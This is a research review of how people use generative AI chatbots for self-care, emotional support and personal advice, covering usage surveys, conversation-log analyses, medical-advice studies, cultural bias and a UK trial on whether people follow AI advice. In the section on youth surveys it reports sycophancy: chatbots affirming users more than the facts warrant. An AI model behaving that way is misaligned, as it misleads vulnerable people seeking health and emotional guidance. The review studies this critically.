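# Generative AI for emotional self-care, personal advice and reflective self-expression: what the research on users shows

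## What people do when they use generative AI for self-care

Self-care is what people do themselves to maintain, recover or improve their health and well-being. The term was once used mainly in medicine, where it described a person with diabetes or heart failure taking medication and keeping to a diet, and in professions such as nursing and social work, whose members practise it to avoid burnout. In everyday speech it now also covers sleep, exercise, friendships, money and phone use. Generative AI produces new text, images, sound or music in response to a request. Most people know it through chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which run on large language models (LLMs), the kind of generative AI that produces text. A prompt is what a user writes to the model to get a response, and the term also covers the standing instructions that an app's designer writes in advance. An LLM composes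 its reply from patterns in the very large body of text used to train it. It can therefore write fluently about almost any worry a user describes, and it can produce falsehoods just as fluently, an error researchers call hallucination.

### From search engines to chatbots

Software for self-care is much older than ChatGPT. Mood-tracking apps chart the feelings users record, and meditation apps play recorded exercises. For most other questions people used search engines, and so many looked up their symptoms that researchers adopted the nickname "Dr Google". *Studying Self-Care with Generative AI Tools* (Capel, Ploderer and colleagues, 2024) traces this history through research in human-computer interaction (HCI), the study of how people use technology. It cites a 2015 review of 30 HCI papers on self-care technologies. A later review covered 32 papers on depression, anxiety and bipolar disorder,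 in which self-tracking was the most common topic. Tracking helped with things people could control, such as sleep, exercise and eating, but they also needed a plan that suited their circumstances.

With all of these tools, users had to work out for themselves how the material applied to their situation. A tracker shows users their own entries, a meditation recording is the same for everyone, and a search engine returns pages that match keywords, leaving the reader to decide which are relevant. With an LLM, someone can describe their night shifts, a toddler who will not sleep and a quarrel with a sister, and get a reply that addresses all three. Some systems also use a survey or earlier conversations to adapt their answers to the user, which researchers call personalisation.

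Capel and colleagues treat asking a chatbot for advice as different from looking something up, because their participants asked about their own situations and usually got suggestions rather than facts. The same kind of request can also lead generative AI to make something, such as a bedtime story about a particular child's favourite animal or a picture in colours that match a bad mood.

Some health searching has since moved to chatbots. One in four Americans use them to work out what is causing their symptoms, according to Salud America!'s *Chatbot Diagnosis*, which summarises a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 American adults in June 2026. Nearly all of those who use chatbots for health call the information helpful, according to Pew Research Center's *From diagnoses to treatments* (2026), but this is the users' own rating, and they often have no way to check the information.

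### Five practices

The study by Capel and colleagues is the usual starting point for describing what people do with these systems beyond asking about symptoms. Few qualitative studies had examined this when they presented it at Designing Interactive Systems, an HCI conference, in 2024. The first five authors began by studying themselves because they believed researchers should disclose their own experience when studying something so personal. They then recruited 24 adults in Australia through personal networks, a student well-being group and a university web page. Including the five authors, the 29 participants were aged 19 to 64; 20 identified as female and 14 were students. Their concerns included pregnancy, stress, sleep, parenting, recovery from surgery and long-standing mental health problems.

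Each participant went through three stages. The first was a workshop of one to two hours, mostly held over video. The researchers asked what participants already did for self-care, explained that AI systems can produce false information, and showed examples of using AI to get health advice, list a hundred things to be grateful for, make an image of a feeling, and turn a negative thought into a more positive one. Participants then brainstormed their own uses. For the next two weeks, they tried these out in daily life and filled in a short online form once a day. They recorded the activity, the prompt or a screenshot, a rating of how accurate and trustworthy the content was, anything worrying or surprising, and how they felt afterwards. The researchers kept the form brief because they expected some entries to be sensitive and did not want the diary to be a burden. The diary was mainly meant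 to help participants remember what had happened when they were interviewed for 40 to 60 minutes in the third stage.

The analysis used grounded theory, a method for building categories from interviews and notes without a prior hypothesis. Researchers label passages (called coding), compare each new passage with earlier ones, and group the labels into categories. They then look for more participants who might test or extend the categories, and stop when new participants no longer change them. The five researchers' own diaries yielded two categories, asking for advice and making images of feelings. The first five recruited participants added three more. Capel and colleagues then recruited the other 19 to check and refine the categories.

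They ended with five practices. The counts add up to 49 because many people took up more than one.

| Practice | People (of 29) | What the person does | Who is treated as the one who knows | Form of the exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice seeking | 22 | Asks the AI what to do about their own situation, usually with little follow-up | Mostly the AI | Text chat |
| Resource creation | 12 | Has the AI make something to use in self-care, such as a guided meditation or a bedtime story | Nearer the AI | Text, images, voice or sound |
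| Therapeutic self-expression | 9 | Uses AI in creative work, such as images, music or journal writing, to express and examine feelings | Mostly the person | Often images or music made from words |
| Mentorship | 5 | Returns to the AI over days or weeks about different sides of the same concern | Between the two | Text chat |
| Social simulation | 1 | Has the AI play out a social situation in order to try different responses | Nearer the person | Text |

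Advice seeking dominated even more by number of coded passages than by number of participants. In their appendix, Capel and colleagues list 105 passages coded as advice seeking, 29 as self-expression, 26 as resource creation, 6 as mentorship and 2 as simulation. But much of the advice seeking was brief experimentation that did not become part of participants' routines, whereas those who took up mentorship or self-expression continued for the full two weeks and spoke well of what it added.

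The last two columns of the table are the axes of the framework. One is the locus of expertise, or whether the AI or the user is treated as the expert. A person who asks for help with sleep defers to the AI, but a person who makes a picture of their own sadness cannot defer in the same way, because nobody else can say whether the picture is right. Mentorship falls in between, as participants who had an AI coach or counsellor also argued with it and compared its suggestions with their own experience. A false claim about diet may harm a user who has come for expert guidance, while a user whose image misses the mood only has to try again. This fits Capel and colleagues' finding that concerns about accuracy centred on advice and mentorship.

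The other axis is modality, the form an exchange takes, such as text, image, voice or music. Advice and mentorship stayed in text, which was enough for most purposes because people could put their concerns into words. Pictures would have helped with physical matters, such as yoga positions or wound care. In self-expression, several participants valued images and music because they were vaguer than words. Capel and colleagues warn designers against adding voices and pictures to every tool on the assumption that more forms are better.

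The expertise axis is less clear-cut than it looks on the diagram. Capel and colleagues define expertise as a person's knowledge of how to care for their own health and well-being, yet they place resource creation towards the AI side because the system can produce a story or a meditation that would take the user a long time to make. Being able to make a resource is different from knowing what will help. A parent who asks the AI for a bedtime story, for example, may already know what the child needs. The axis works best for separating advice from self-expression, and the positions in between are debatable.

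### What the counts can bear

Twenty-two of the 29 participants asked AI for self-care advice, but this proportion can't be generalised to the wider population, because all of them already practised self-care regularly and were interested in trying new technology for it. Capel and colleagues note that they had no participants who struggle with self-care itself, for instance because of several chronic illnesses or a lack of money and support. The researchers also showed participants examples of what to try, and to encourage variety they added uses that earlier participants had come up with. This is legitimate in grounded theory, which aims to find the range of a practice, but it means that the frequencies partly reflect the examples. Only one participant tried social simulation, which shows that people can use AI this way but not how many would.

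The same workshop may have made participants more careful than ordinary users. They had heard there about false information and been advised to open a separate account to protect their privacy, and Capel and colleagues suspect that some then kept sensitive topics out of their prompts. The researchers were still surprised by how much participants told the AI, including things they would not tell the research team. Sharing private things about oneself, which psychologists call self-disclosure, raised the worry that users might grow attached to a listener that never seems to judge. A more serious condition is emotional dependence, in which people need the AI to manage their feelings and become distressed without it or neglect other sources of support. Two weeks of diary notes are not enough to show whether any participants were becoming dependent.

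The participants used tools from 2023 and 2024. Nineteen of the 29 used ChatGPT 3.5, which newer models have since replaced, and the image generators were of the same generation. Features that let users upload a picture or set up their own version of ChatGPT were released too late for the trial. The complaints about generic answers and images that didn't match the prompt therefore apply to old products, as does the participants' general satisfaction with accuracy. The five practices are less dated because they describe what people want from the exchange.

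Capel and colleagues also did not measure whether anyone's well-being improved. They used diaries and interviews to learn what people did and how they explained it. Measuring improvement takes a different kind of study. A within-subjects design compares the same people before and after using the tool, or with and without it, but leaves open whether they would have felt better anyway. A randomised controlled trial assigns people to conditions by chance, so that differences in outcome can be attributed to the condition.

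### How many people do it

Later surveys have used much larger samples, though they mostly cover emotional support and mental health, a narrower field than self-care. Russell and colleagues (2026), in *JAMA Network Open*, asked 1,500 Americans aged 18 to 24 whether they had used chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Character.AI for advice or support with psychological difficulties. Of these, 34% had done so at some point and 27% in the past month, according to Khusainov (2026) in the Russian periodical *Medical Insider*. About four in five of those who had ever used chatbots this way had therefore done so recently, rather than only trying it once the year before.

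The recent users were more likely than the others to have marked symptoms of depression and anxiety. They also talked about their problems with friends and family more often, which suggests that they did not use chatbots for lack of anyone else to talk to. They were no more likely to see a psychologist, psychotherapist or psychiatrist, even though people with worse symptoms would ordinarily have more reason to seek professional help. Because the survey took place at one point in time, it cannot show whether distress leads to chatbot use or the reverse, though the first seems more likely.

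Dorit Hadar Shoval and colleagues found much the same link with distress among adults of all ages. Their study, *AI-Mediated Mental Health Support*, covers 584 people who already used generative AI. Of these, 29.3% had turned to it for emotional support or advice on coping, as had 47.0% of those in severe distress. Gawel (2026), in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*, rounds the first figure to nearly a third of adult users but leaves out that the sample was Israeli. Gawel also omits that the figure counts anyone who had done this at least once, as Blizovsky (2026) makes clear in the Israeli science magazine *Hayadan*. The figure therefore does not distinguish people who tried it once from those who confide in a chatbot daily.

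Hadar Shoval and colleagues also tested whether the way people relate to others predicts this use. They looked at attachment anxiety, which is a fear of being abandoned or unloved, and attachment avoidance, which is a discomfort with closeness and with relying on anyone. Anxiously attached people turned to AI more, but the link mostly disappeared once the researchers accounted for distress. Avoidant people turned to it less than others who were equally distressed, so their reluctance to ask for help seems to extend to software.

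Figures are lower when a survey counts all adults, including those who don't use chatbots. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) reports that, in a February 2026 survey, 10% of American adults said they had ever used chatbots for emotional support or advice, and 4% for companionship. 20% had used them for medical advice and 20% for information on diet and fitness, both of which count as self-care in Capel and colleagues' sense. Most of the gap between Pew's 10% and the Israeli 29.3% arises because Pew's figure includes non-users. *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (Guskin and Schreier, 2026) gives Pew's figure for adults who have ever tried a chatbot as 49%, up from 33% in 2024, so the 10% amounts to about a fifth of users. The rest of the gap may come from the question wording, the country or how each team recruited respondents.

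Age makes a large difference too. Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) puts the share at 20% for those aged 18 to 29, 13% for those aged 30 to 49, 4% for those aged 50 to 64, and 2% for those 65 and over. In *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (2026), McBain, Cantor and colleagues surveyed 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21 in November 2025 and found that 19.2% had asked a chatbot for mental health advice, which corresponds to about 8.2 million young people. AJMC's *AI Chatbot Use for Mental Health Advice Rises Sharply Among US Youth* (2026) gives the share a year earlier as 13.1%. In the 2025 survey, after adjustment for other characteristics, the odds of asking a chatbot for such advice were about twice as high for girls and young women as for boys and young men. They were also nearly twice as high for those who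 had spoken to a physician about their mental health in the previous six months as for those who had not. This seems to conflict with Russell and colleagues' finding about professional help, but talking to a family doctor is a smaller step than seeing a psychologist or psychiatrist.

Of the young people who had asked for such advice, 42.8% did so at least monthly, 63.3% had told nobody about it, and 91.7% rated the advice as somewhat or very helpful. AJMC raises the possibility that the high rating reflects chatbots' tendency to affirm whatever the user brings. Researchers call this sycophancy, meaning that a model agrees with, validates or praises the user more than the facts warrant. If so, users may rate an answer as helpful because it affirms them, even when that affirmation makes it unreliable.

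Some surveys yield far larger numbers. Open Minds' *More Than Half Of Survey Respondents Use AI To Help Manage Stress* reports on a survey of 507 adults that George Mason University commissioned in December 2025. In it, 53.6% used AI for "stress, anxiety, or other mental health needs", and about 15% used chatbots this way every day. That daily figure alone is higher than Pew's figure for people who had ever used chatbots for emotional support. Both surveys covered American adults and were only about two months apart, so growth in use cannot explain the difference. The George Mason category is broader than emotional support, and a person who asks for help with a crowded week at work could fairly say yes to it. The sample was also small. Pew's estimate is safer for the population as a whole, although its question will have missed people who do not think of what they do as emotional support.

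### Shares of people and shares of messages

Records of what users type into chatbots give much smaller numbers. The largest published analysis, by ChatGPT's maker OpenAI and the Harvard economist David Deming, covered 1.5 million conversations at a time when the service had 700 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*. In that analysis, 1.9% of messages fell under relationships and personal reflection. Anthropic classified whole conversations with its model Claude and found that about 6% sought personal guidance, according to the University of Michigan's *People are asking AI models for life advice*.

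A survey can find that a third of young adults use chatbots for support while a log shows that 2% of messages concern it, and both can be right. Suppose 100 people each send 200 messages in a month, and 30 of them each send ten about their feelings. Then 30% of the people have used the chatbot for emotional support, but only 300 of the 20,000 messages, or 1.5%, are about it. Surveys count each person once, whereas logs count messages, so someone who works with a chatbot all day can outweigh dozens who open it after an argument at home. The time period also widens the gap, because a survey that asks whether people have "ever" used a chatbot for support includes those who did so only once, while a sample of messages covers only the sampling period.

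The categories also differ. A question about a sleep schedule or an exercise plan is self-care but would hardly count as personal reflection, so the 1.9% leaves out much of what the participants in Australia did. The results also depend on whether researchers classify messages or conversations, because forty messages about one break-up can count as forty items or as one.

United Nations University's *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT* uses the 1.9% figure to argue that the idea of AI as therapist and companion is a myth. But 1.9% of 2.5 billion is more than 47 million messages a day. The percentage is useful for judging what people mostly use ChatGPT for, but it is of little help to a doctor or parent who wants to know how likely a particular young person is to have confided in a chatbot.

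Forum posts, by contrast, make emotional use look more common than it is. A *Harvard Business Review* article named therapy and companionship as the top use of generative AI. Deming objected in the newsletter Forklightning that the ranking was based on discussions on sites such as Reddit and Quora instead of on the messages people send to chatbots. People are more likely to post about a chatbot that helped them through a divorce than about one that reworded an email.

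## Asking for advice: what the user tells the AI and how good the answer is

Advice seeking was the most common of the five practices, and the exchange is usually short. The user describes a situation and asks what to do, the model replies with suggestions, and the user follows a few of them and ignores the rest or checks them elsewhere. In the study by Capel and colleagues, 17 participants asked about their physical well-being, 14 about their mental well-being and 12 about their social lives. Because the exchange is so short, the opening message is often the only information the model has about the person.

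### From the question to the decision

*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) shows ChatGPT's reply in July 2026 to a misspelled one-line message about throwing up and maybe having food poisoning. The message leaves out the person's age, how long they have been vomiting, what medicines they take and whether they can keep water down. An immediate answer has to rest on assumptions about these details, and it will tend to suit whoever usually writes such a message. ChatGPT suggested small sips of fluid, bland food and rest, then listed warning signs. It asked about age, other illnesses and recent meals only at the end.

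Hua and colleagues then suppose that the user has diabetes and has skipped an insulin injection. Vomiting with stomach pain and odd breathing could then mean diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood that needs emergency treatment. The questions at the end of ChatGPT's answer might have revealed this, but a person who feels that ill may stop reading at the advice about toast and bananas.

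Users have to decide whether to check the answer. Some of Capel and colleagues' participants used Perplexity, a chatbot that links to its sources. A few took the links as confirmation of the answer, while others found them irrelevant or unreliable. One of the researchers had stopped googling things since putting ChatGPT on his phone. Checking takes effort, and participants were more likely to do it when a mistake could be serious.

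### What three participants told the AI

P13, a participant in Capel and colleagues' study, was 53 and had retired for medical reasons. She was due at a dinner where guests would change tables, and she expected strangers to ask what she did for work. If she just said she was retired, she expected more questions because she looked too young for it. She put all this into a long prompt to Microsoft Copilot and added that she did not want to tell people she had just met why she had stopped working. Copilot's suggestions sounded to her like things people would really say, and she felt less ambivalent about going. Her explanation of why "I'm retired" would not work was especially useful because it ruled out the most obvious suggestion.

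P14, a student from Thailand who had lived in Australia for ten years, asked ChatGPT for healthy recipes during her pregnancy. It suggested Western food unless she specified Thai dishes. She could correct this in a few words because the wrong cuisine is easy to recognise, but a cultural assumption in advice about a marriage or an ageing parent is harder to spot.

P9 had been ill for two years without a diagnosis. Search engines had given her countless results, many irrelevant. She typed all her symptoms into ChatGPT, described how they occurred and asked which conditions could fit. She then looked up each one and listed those that nobody had tested her for, so that she could take the list to a specialist in rare diseases. ChatGPT's answer also helped her decide to see that specialist. Capel and colleagues do not report whether any of the conditions was correct. But a wrong entry on the list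 would probably lead to a few minutes of unnecessary reading or an unnecessary test, which is much less risky than treating herself for the wrong condition.

Capel and colleagues found that broad questions with little context often brought generic replies, but some participants were reluctant to give more detail. One participant, P29, felt vulnerable after telling ChatGPT about his negative feelings because he did not know how a company might later use that information.

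Suppose someone writes to an AI, "I'm tired all the time. What can I do?" The model can only offer advice that suits most tired people, such as a regular bedtime, less caffeine, more exercise and a visit to the doctor if the tiredness continues.

The same person could have written: "I'm 46 and work in a bakery, so I get up at half past three. I've done that for years on seven hours' sleep and felt fine. For the past month I've been worn out by mid-morning. I gave up afternoon coffee and it made no difference. The only other change is a blood pressure tablet I started five weeks ago. Should I wait or see someone?"

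A model no longer needs to bring up bedtime or coffee. It can point out that the tiredness began soon after the new tablet, that some blood pressure drugs cause tiredness, and that a pharmacist or doctor could say whether this one does. It can also warn against stopping the tablet without asking one of them first. This fits the writer's question, which was whether to wait. But the model still does not know whether the writer snores loudly or has heavy periods. Either could matter, and the writer may not think to mention them. Length alone would not have helped, because a longer message that described only the early mornings and left out the tablet would have given the model a worse clue to the cause.

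### Whether the model asks

Users often leave out details because they do not know which ones are important, according to *What's Up, Doc?* (2025), an analysis of real health conversations with chatbots. One user asked how to lower a lab value and only later mentioned that a clinician had said it was genetic and not something they could act on. Doctors learn to take a history because patients omit such details, so it would be useful to know whether chatbots also ask for them.

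Hua and colleagues wrote four cases that open with a vague message and ran them on three models chosen to approximate ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. In 9 of the 12 first replies, the model gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. When the researchers added a short instruction to ask first, this fell to none of 12. They also ran some cases with a simulated patient who revealed medical facts only when asked. In one case, the patient had diabetes and had skipped insulin. Before the script disclosed the skipped insulin, the diabetes came up in one of three runs without the instruction and in none of three with it. After the disclosure, all the models recognised the danger, so they had the medical knowledge but had not asked the question that would have let them use it. This is a small demonstration, with one run per case, model and condition, but larger tests have found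 similar problems. Hua, Na and Ayubcha (2026), in *CARE-Bench*, tested 11 models on 269 points in medical conversations. Where the right step was to ask for more information, the models did so only 33.5% of the time, even with a brief guiding prompt.

More capable models do not necessarily ask better questions. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaChatBench*, had 20 recent models talk to simulated users with different habits and needs. The health score reflects how fully a model covered what a good consultation should ask about. Claude Opus 5.5, which had the best average across subjects, scored 59.9 in health and GPT-6 Astra scored 59.0, though both scored above 94 in coding and mathematics. MiniMax M3 had the highest health score, 62.3, but the lowest average across subjects. The scales differ between subjects, so health scores are not directly comparable with coding scores, but the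 change in ranking is large.

People seem to like it when an AI asks them for context. For *Towards Better Health Conversations*, Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025) built a version of Google's Gemini that does this. They had 130 people try both it and the ordinary Gemini 2.5 Flash on their own health questions, in random order and without knowing which was which. Participants rated the version that asked questions as more helpful, more relevant and better tailored to them. In earlier interviews, people valued the questions even when they delayed the answer by several turns. However, the researchers excluded mental health questions, and the new version also had a different screen layout, which may explain some of the preference. The ratings also don't measure the accuracy of the answers.

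Missing context can also make ordinary advice unsafe. For *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) collected answers from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to general questions about health and money, and had another AI model rate their safety from 1 to 7. Without any information about the user, the rating model scored the answers at about 5, or "safe". When told that the user was highly vulnerable, for instance because of low income, isolation and chronic illness, it scored the same answers at about 3, or "somewhat unsafe". Adding up to five facts about the user to the question raised this score to almost 4. The exact figures depend on the rating model, and the researchers did not check its ratings against those of human experts.

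Kempermann and colleagues also asked regular chatbot users to rank 14 kinds of personal facts by how likely they would be to mention them. In health, an average of 4.5 of the users' top five were also in the top five that professionals considered most relevant to safe advice. These users seemed to know what matters, but they were choosing from a list, which people do not have when they start a chat. A few standard questions at the start might therefore get much of the information that users leave out. Outside health, *HelpBench* (2026) found that about one in ten answers on privacy, safety and security contained potentially problematic or harmful advice, often because the model did not account for the context.

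### Compared with advice from other people

*When AI Gives Advice* (Kumar, Chahal and colleagues, 2026) compared advice from chatbots and online forums in two studies with 210 raters in total. The first study used 50 posts from r/getdisciplined, a Reddit forum where people ask for help with self-discipline. Each post came with four replies: the top-voted comment, another highly rated comment, and one answer each from GPT-4o and GPT-5.

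The 161 raters worked as teachers, human resources staff, career coaches, counsellors, personal trainers and the like. Kumar and colleagues call them experts but concede that the word may not strictly apply. Each read two posts and judged the replies without knowing where they came from. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated whether a reply was:

- likely to be effective
- clear and thorough
- supportive and respectful
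- tailored to the person
- more concerned with pleasing the person than with objective guidance (the measure of sycophancy)
- from someone whose advice they would seek again

They then ranked the four replies twice, once by overall quality and once by how much good each would do the person over several months.

Raters preferred both GPT-4o and GPT-5 to the top-voted human comment, and by a wider margin when they thought about the long term. GPT-4o also scored better than GPT-5 on every measure except sycophancy, where raters found GPT-5 slightly less eager to please. Kumar and colleagues conclude that doing better on general benchmarks does not automatically make a model a better adviser. That is plausible, but these results support it only weakly, because the differences in ratings were small and there was no significant difference between the two models in either ranking. OpenAI has since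 released newer models.

Raters could often tell which replies came from AI but still preferred them. GPT-4o might have seen some of the Reddit threads in training, so Kumar and colleagues repeated the comparison on 20 posts from November 2025, after the model's training data ended. Raters again preferred GPT-4o's replies, though this time the raters were three of the paper's authors.

In the second study, the researchers tested whether people and AI could give better advice together. For each of 25 posts, they had an LLM revise both the top Reddit comment and GPT-4o's answer in two ways, once by finding gaps itself and once by following the changes that raters in the first study had asked for. A new group of 49 raters most often chose the human comment with the LLM's own edits as best overall, but preferred GPT-4o's answer with the LLM's own edits for long-term benefit. The human comment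 revised with the raters' feedback came last on both measures, although people were least likely to take it for AI.

Length may explain part of this. The original Reddit comments averaged 113 words, compared with 317 after the LLM edited them by itself and 120 after it edited them with feedback. Raters may have preferred the extra substance or just the look of a fuller answer. The study cannot show which, because it did not hold length constant.

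Ratings like these are good evidence of how advice comes across, which matters because people are unlikely to try advice that confuses or insults them. The ratings are weaker evidence that the advice is right, because the raters knew the person with the problem only from a post. If the poster had left out a sick parent or a second job, the raters could not mark a reply down for ignoring it. Kempermann and colleagues' rating model had the same limitation, since it scored answers without knowing the user. Kumar and colleagues also did not test the advice for safety or follow anyone to see what happened, so other studies are needed to show whether people act on such advice and benefit from it.

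The models did well at structured, coach-like guidance, but that may not be what people want from an adviser. In a survey of 148 students, also by Kumar and colleagues, many said they would rather take a personal problem to a friend-like chatbot or an ordinary one such as ChatGPT than to a coach.

### The model alone and the model in a user's hands

Medical scenarios allow a stricter test because doctors can agree on the answer in advance. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) ran such a test at the Oxford Internet Institute with 1,298 UK adults, reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the right level of care for each, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

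The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Participants read a scenario as if it were happening to them, chose a level of care and named the conditions they had in mind. Each group completed 600 scenarios. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

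| Task | Model alone | People using a model | People using their usual sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name at least one relevant condition | 94.9% | Under 34.5% | Better, with 1.76 times the odds |
| Choose the right level of care | 56.3% | Under 44.2% | No significant difference |

Accuracy in naming conditions fell in two stages. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, compared with 94.9% of cases when they were given the full text. Users had evidently not passed on everything that mattered. The larger drop came afterwards, when participants left the relevant condition out of their final answers. The models had suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of these were correct, so users had to work out which ones to keep. They did hardly better than chance, since 38.7% of the conditions they finally named were correct.

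Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and in seven of those the user mentioned more symptoms later. Small differences in wording also changed the models' advice unpredictably. Two people described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, in very similar terms. One was told to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Some users trusted the model because it seemed confident. One held back a symptom to test whether its suggestions were right.

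In the press release for their study, *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice*, Bean, Rocher and colleagues (2026) call chatbots less helpful than search engines. This is true of naming conditions, but the groups did about equally poorly at deciding where to go for help. The models alone were not very good at that decision either, so even a user who passed on every detail and followed the advice exactly would often have gone to the wrong place.

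The participants were acting out a written case, so they had neither a real patient's fear nor a real patient's knowledge of their own body. The data come from August to October 2024, so the models are also old. Newer models have more medical knowledge, but that may not be enough to improve their advice. Kopka, He and Feufel (2026), in *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, tested 22 ChatGPT models on 45 written cases. The best model gave the right advice in 74% of cases, and newer models were no better overall.

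Bean and colleagues also had an LLM play the patients in place of the human participants. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did, and their results did not predict which scenarios real people would find hard. This is a reason for caution about *PersonaChatBench* and Hua and colleagues' tests, which also used simulated users. If real users are worse at describing their symptoms than simulated ones, chatbots may do worse with them than those tests suggest.

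### Whose way of life the advice assumes

P14's recipes are a mild example of a broader tendency. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) put ten dilemmas to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on behalf of users from ten countries. The dilemmas included an arranged match with no emotional connection, a husband who wants his wife to give up her career, and an eldest child with a job offer abroad and ageing parents at home. Two other AI models scored the 840 answers from 1 (putting family and community first) to 5 (putting the individual first). Jeripity Venkata compared the scores with the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about topics such as divorce, obedience and religion.

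On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than the survey answers from the user's country. The gap was widest for Nigeria, at 1.85 points, and for questions about marriage and women's careers. But at work, the models advised more deference to a manager than the survey answers would suggest. Japan was the only country whose users got less individualist advice than the survey answers suggested. Jeripity Venkata attributes this to outdated stereotypes in the training data.

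The Japanese result is doubtful. On four of the ten dilemmas, Japan's survey benchmark is 5, the top of the scale, so no answer could have come out as too individualist. Nigeria has the opposite problem on the marriage questions, where its benchmark is 1. The scoring models were also given each user's country, which may have influenced their scores. A national average is a questionable standard for advice to one person, who may have told the model something about their own wishes, for example by writing that they feel nothing for the partner their family has chosen.

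*CCD-Bench* (2025) also supports this general direction. It asked models to choose between responses that different cultures would each regard as legitimate, and the models tended to choose Nordic and Germanic ones. It warns that advice that seeks consensus and stresses achievement can seem naive or disrespectful where people expect hierarchy. All its prompts were in English, which may have strengthened the models' preference.

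Users can shift the default by saying where they are from. In Jeripity Venkata's test, all three models gave less individualist advice when the prompt named a country. The language of the question had less consistent effects. When the country was already stated, asking in the local language made Claude's advice more oriented towards family and community and Gemini's more individualist, with no clear change in GPT-5.4's. *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (2026) likewise distinguishes between describing a user's background to a model and having it write in that user's language. Naming a country can also lead the model to make assumptions about what people there are like. P14 avoided this by asking for Thai dishes, which specified the food she wanted and left ChatGPT less to assume about her.

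## Whether people follow AI advice and whether it improves their well-being

To find out whether advice helps, researchers have to follow up with the people who received it. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) did this in a randomised controlled trial with 2,302 UK residents, reported in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*. Most of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. About three in four people who discussed a personal problem with GPT-4o later reported following its advice. Two to three weeks after the conversation, however, their well-being had improved no more than that of people who had talked to the same model about their hobbies.

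### How the trial worked

The participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and broadly matched the UK population. In July 2025 they filled in questionnaires about their mood and well-being, chose a topic (health, relationships or careers), and then answered 16 questions about it, such as whether they often had difficulty sleeping or felt overdue for promotion. The researchers randomly assigned them to nine groups, and everyone talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes.

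Eight of the groups, 2,046 people in all, discussed a personal problem with the model. The researchers wrote two versions of each of three instructions in the model's prompt and used all eight combinations (a 2 × 2 × 2 design).

| Instruction | Half of the advice groups | The other half |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Keep the user safe | Rely on evidence, check whether a suggestion could be unsuitable, refer to an expert where needed |
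| Actionability | Give any helpful advice, like a good friend | Give specific steps, like a counsellor, therapist or doctor |
| Personalisation | No personal profile | The user's demographics, questionnaire scores and answers about the problem |

The other 256 people, the control group, talked about a hobby or interest with a version of GPT-4o that had no instructions about safety or advice. Two to three weeks later, about 95% of all participants filled in the questionnaires again and reported whether they had followed the advice. Dropout was similar across the groups, so it probably did not distort the comparison.

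### How many people acted on the advice

In the advice groups, where people discussed a problem, 75.6% reported following the advice, compared with 59.5% in the control group, where people discussed a hobby. The difference is 16.1 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 10 to 22.

GPT-4o also made suggestions in the hobby conversations, about 0.4 per exchange, so a person had many chances in 20 minutes to hear something worth trying. Someone who talked about birdwatching and later visited a reserve the model had mentioned would count as following its advice. The 75.6% rate of following advice therefore partly reflects how readily people take up any suggestion from a long conversation.

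Personalisation raised adherence from 73.6% to 77.7%, an increase of 41 people per thousand (interval 2 to 80). This was a weak test of what personal information can do, because even the prompts without a profile included the user's chosen topic and their answer to a question about it, and users could tell the model more as they talked. Luettgau and colleagues suggest the effect could be larger in products that remember many earlier conversations, which a single session cannot show. *Tailored to you* (2026) studies personalisation over a longer period.

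The other two instructions made no reliable difference to whether people followed the advice, although GPT-4o gave more suggestions when told to be specific. Younger people, religious believers, experienced chatbot users and people who found the advice surprising were more likely to follow it. People who said straight after the conversation that they intended to follow the advice were also more likely to report later that they had. The researchers did not experimentally vary any of these factors, so the links don't show what caused people to act.

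Adherence was highest among people who discussed health (73.0%), followed by relationships (70.5%) and careers (64.8%). All three figures are below the overall rate of 75.6%, so the two calculations must have counted participants differently. The ranking is therefore more informative than the exact percentages.

### Serious problems and high stakes

To test whether people are less likely to follow AI advice about serious problems, the researchers measured seriousness by combining participants' own ratings with an AI model's ratings of the transcripts. Participants most often reported following the advice when their problem was moderately serious. They did so least often when it was very serious, though 62% of that group still reported following it.

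Luettgau and colleagues measured the stakes of the advice separately from the seriousness of the problem, because a serious problem can lead to a harmless suggestion. An AI model picked out the most important piece of advice in each conversation and rated how large its consequences would be, how hard it would be to undo and how long it would take. Adherence stayed above 60% for high-stakes advice and showed no clear decline as the stakes rose. The researchers conclude that users do not rely on AI any less when the stakes are higher.

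The data don't fully support that conclusion. The estimated trend was downward, and its interval (−0.17 to 0.01) only just included zero. The trial also recorded adherence as a single yes or no for each person, while the stakes score described one piece of advice. Someone advised to change career and update their CV could have answered yes after only updating the CV. The trial shows that most people with serious problems acted on something the AI told them, but not how many made large, irreversible changes.

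### How the researchers measured well-being

Participants answered the same questionnaires before the conversation, just after it and at follow-up. The questions covered depression, anxiety, physical symptoms, life satisfaction, social life, feelings about work and current mood. The combined score used 90 of these questions.

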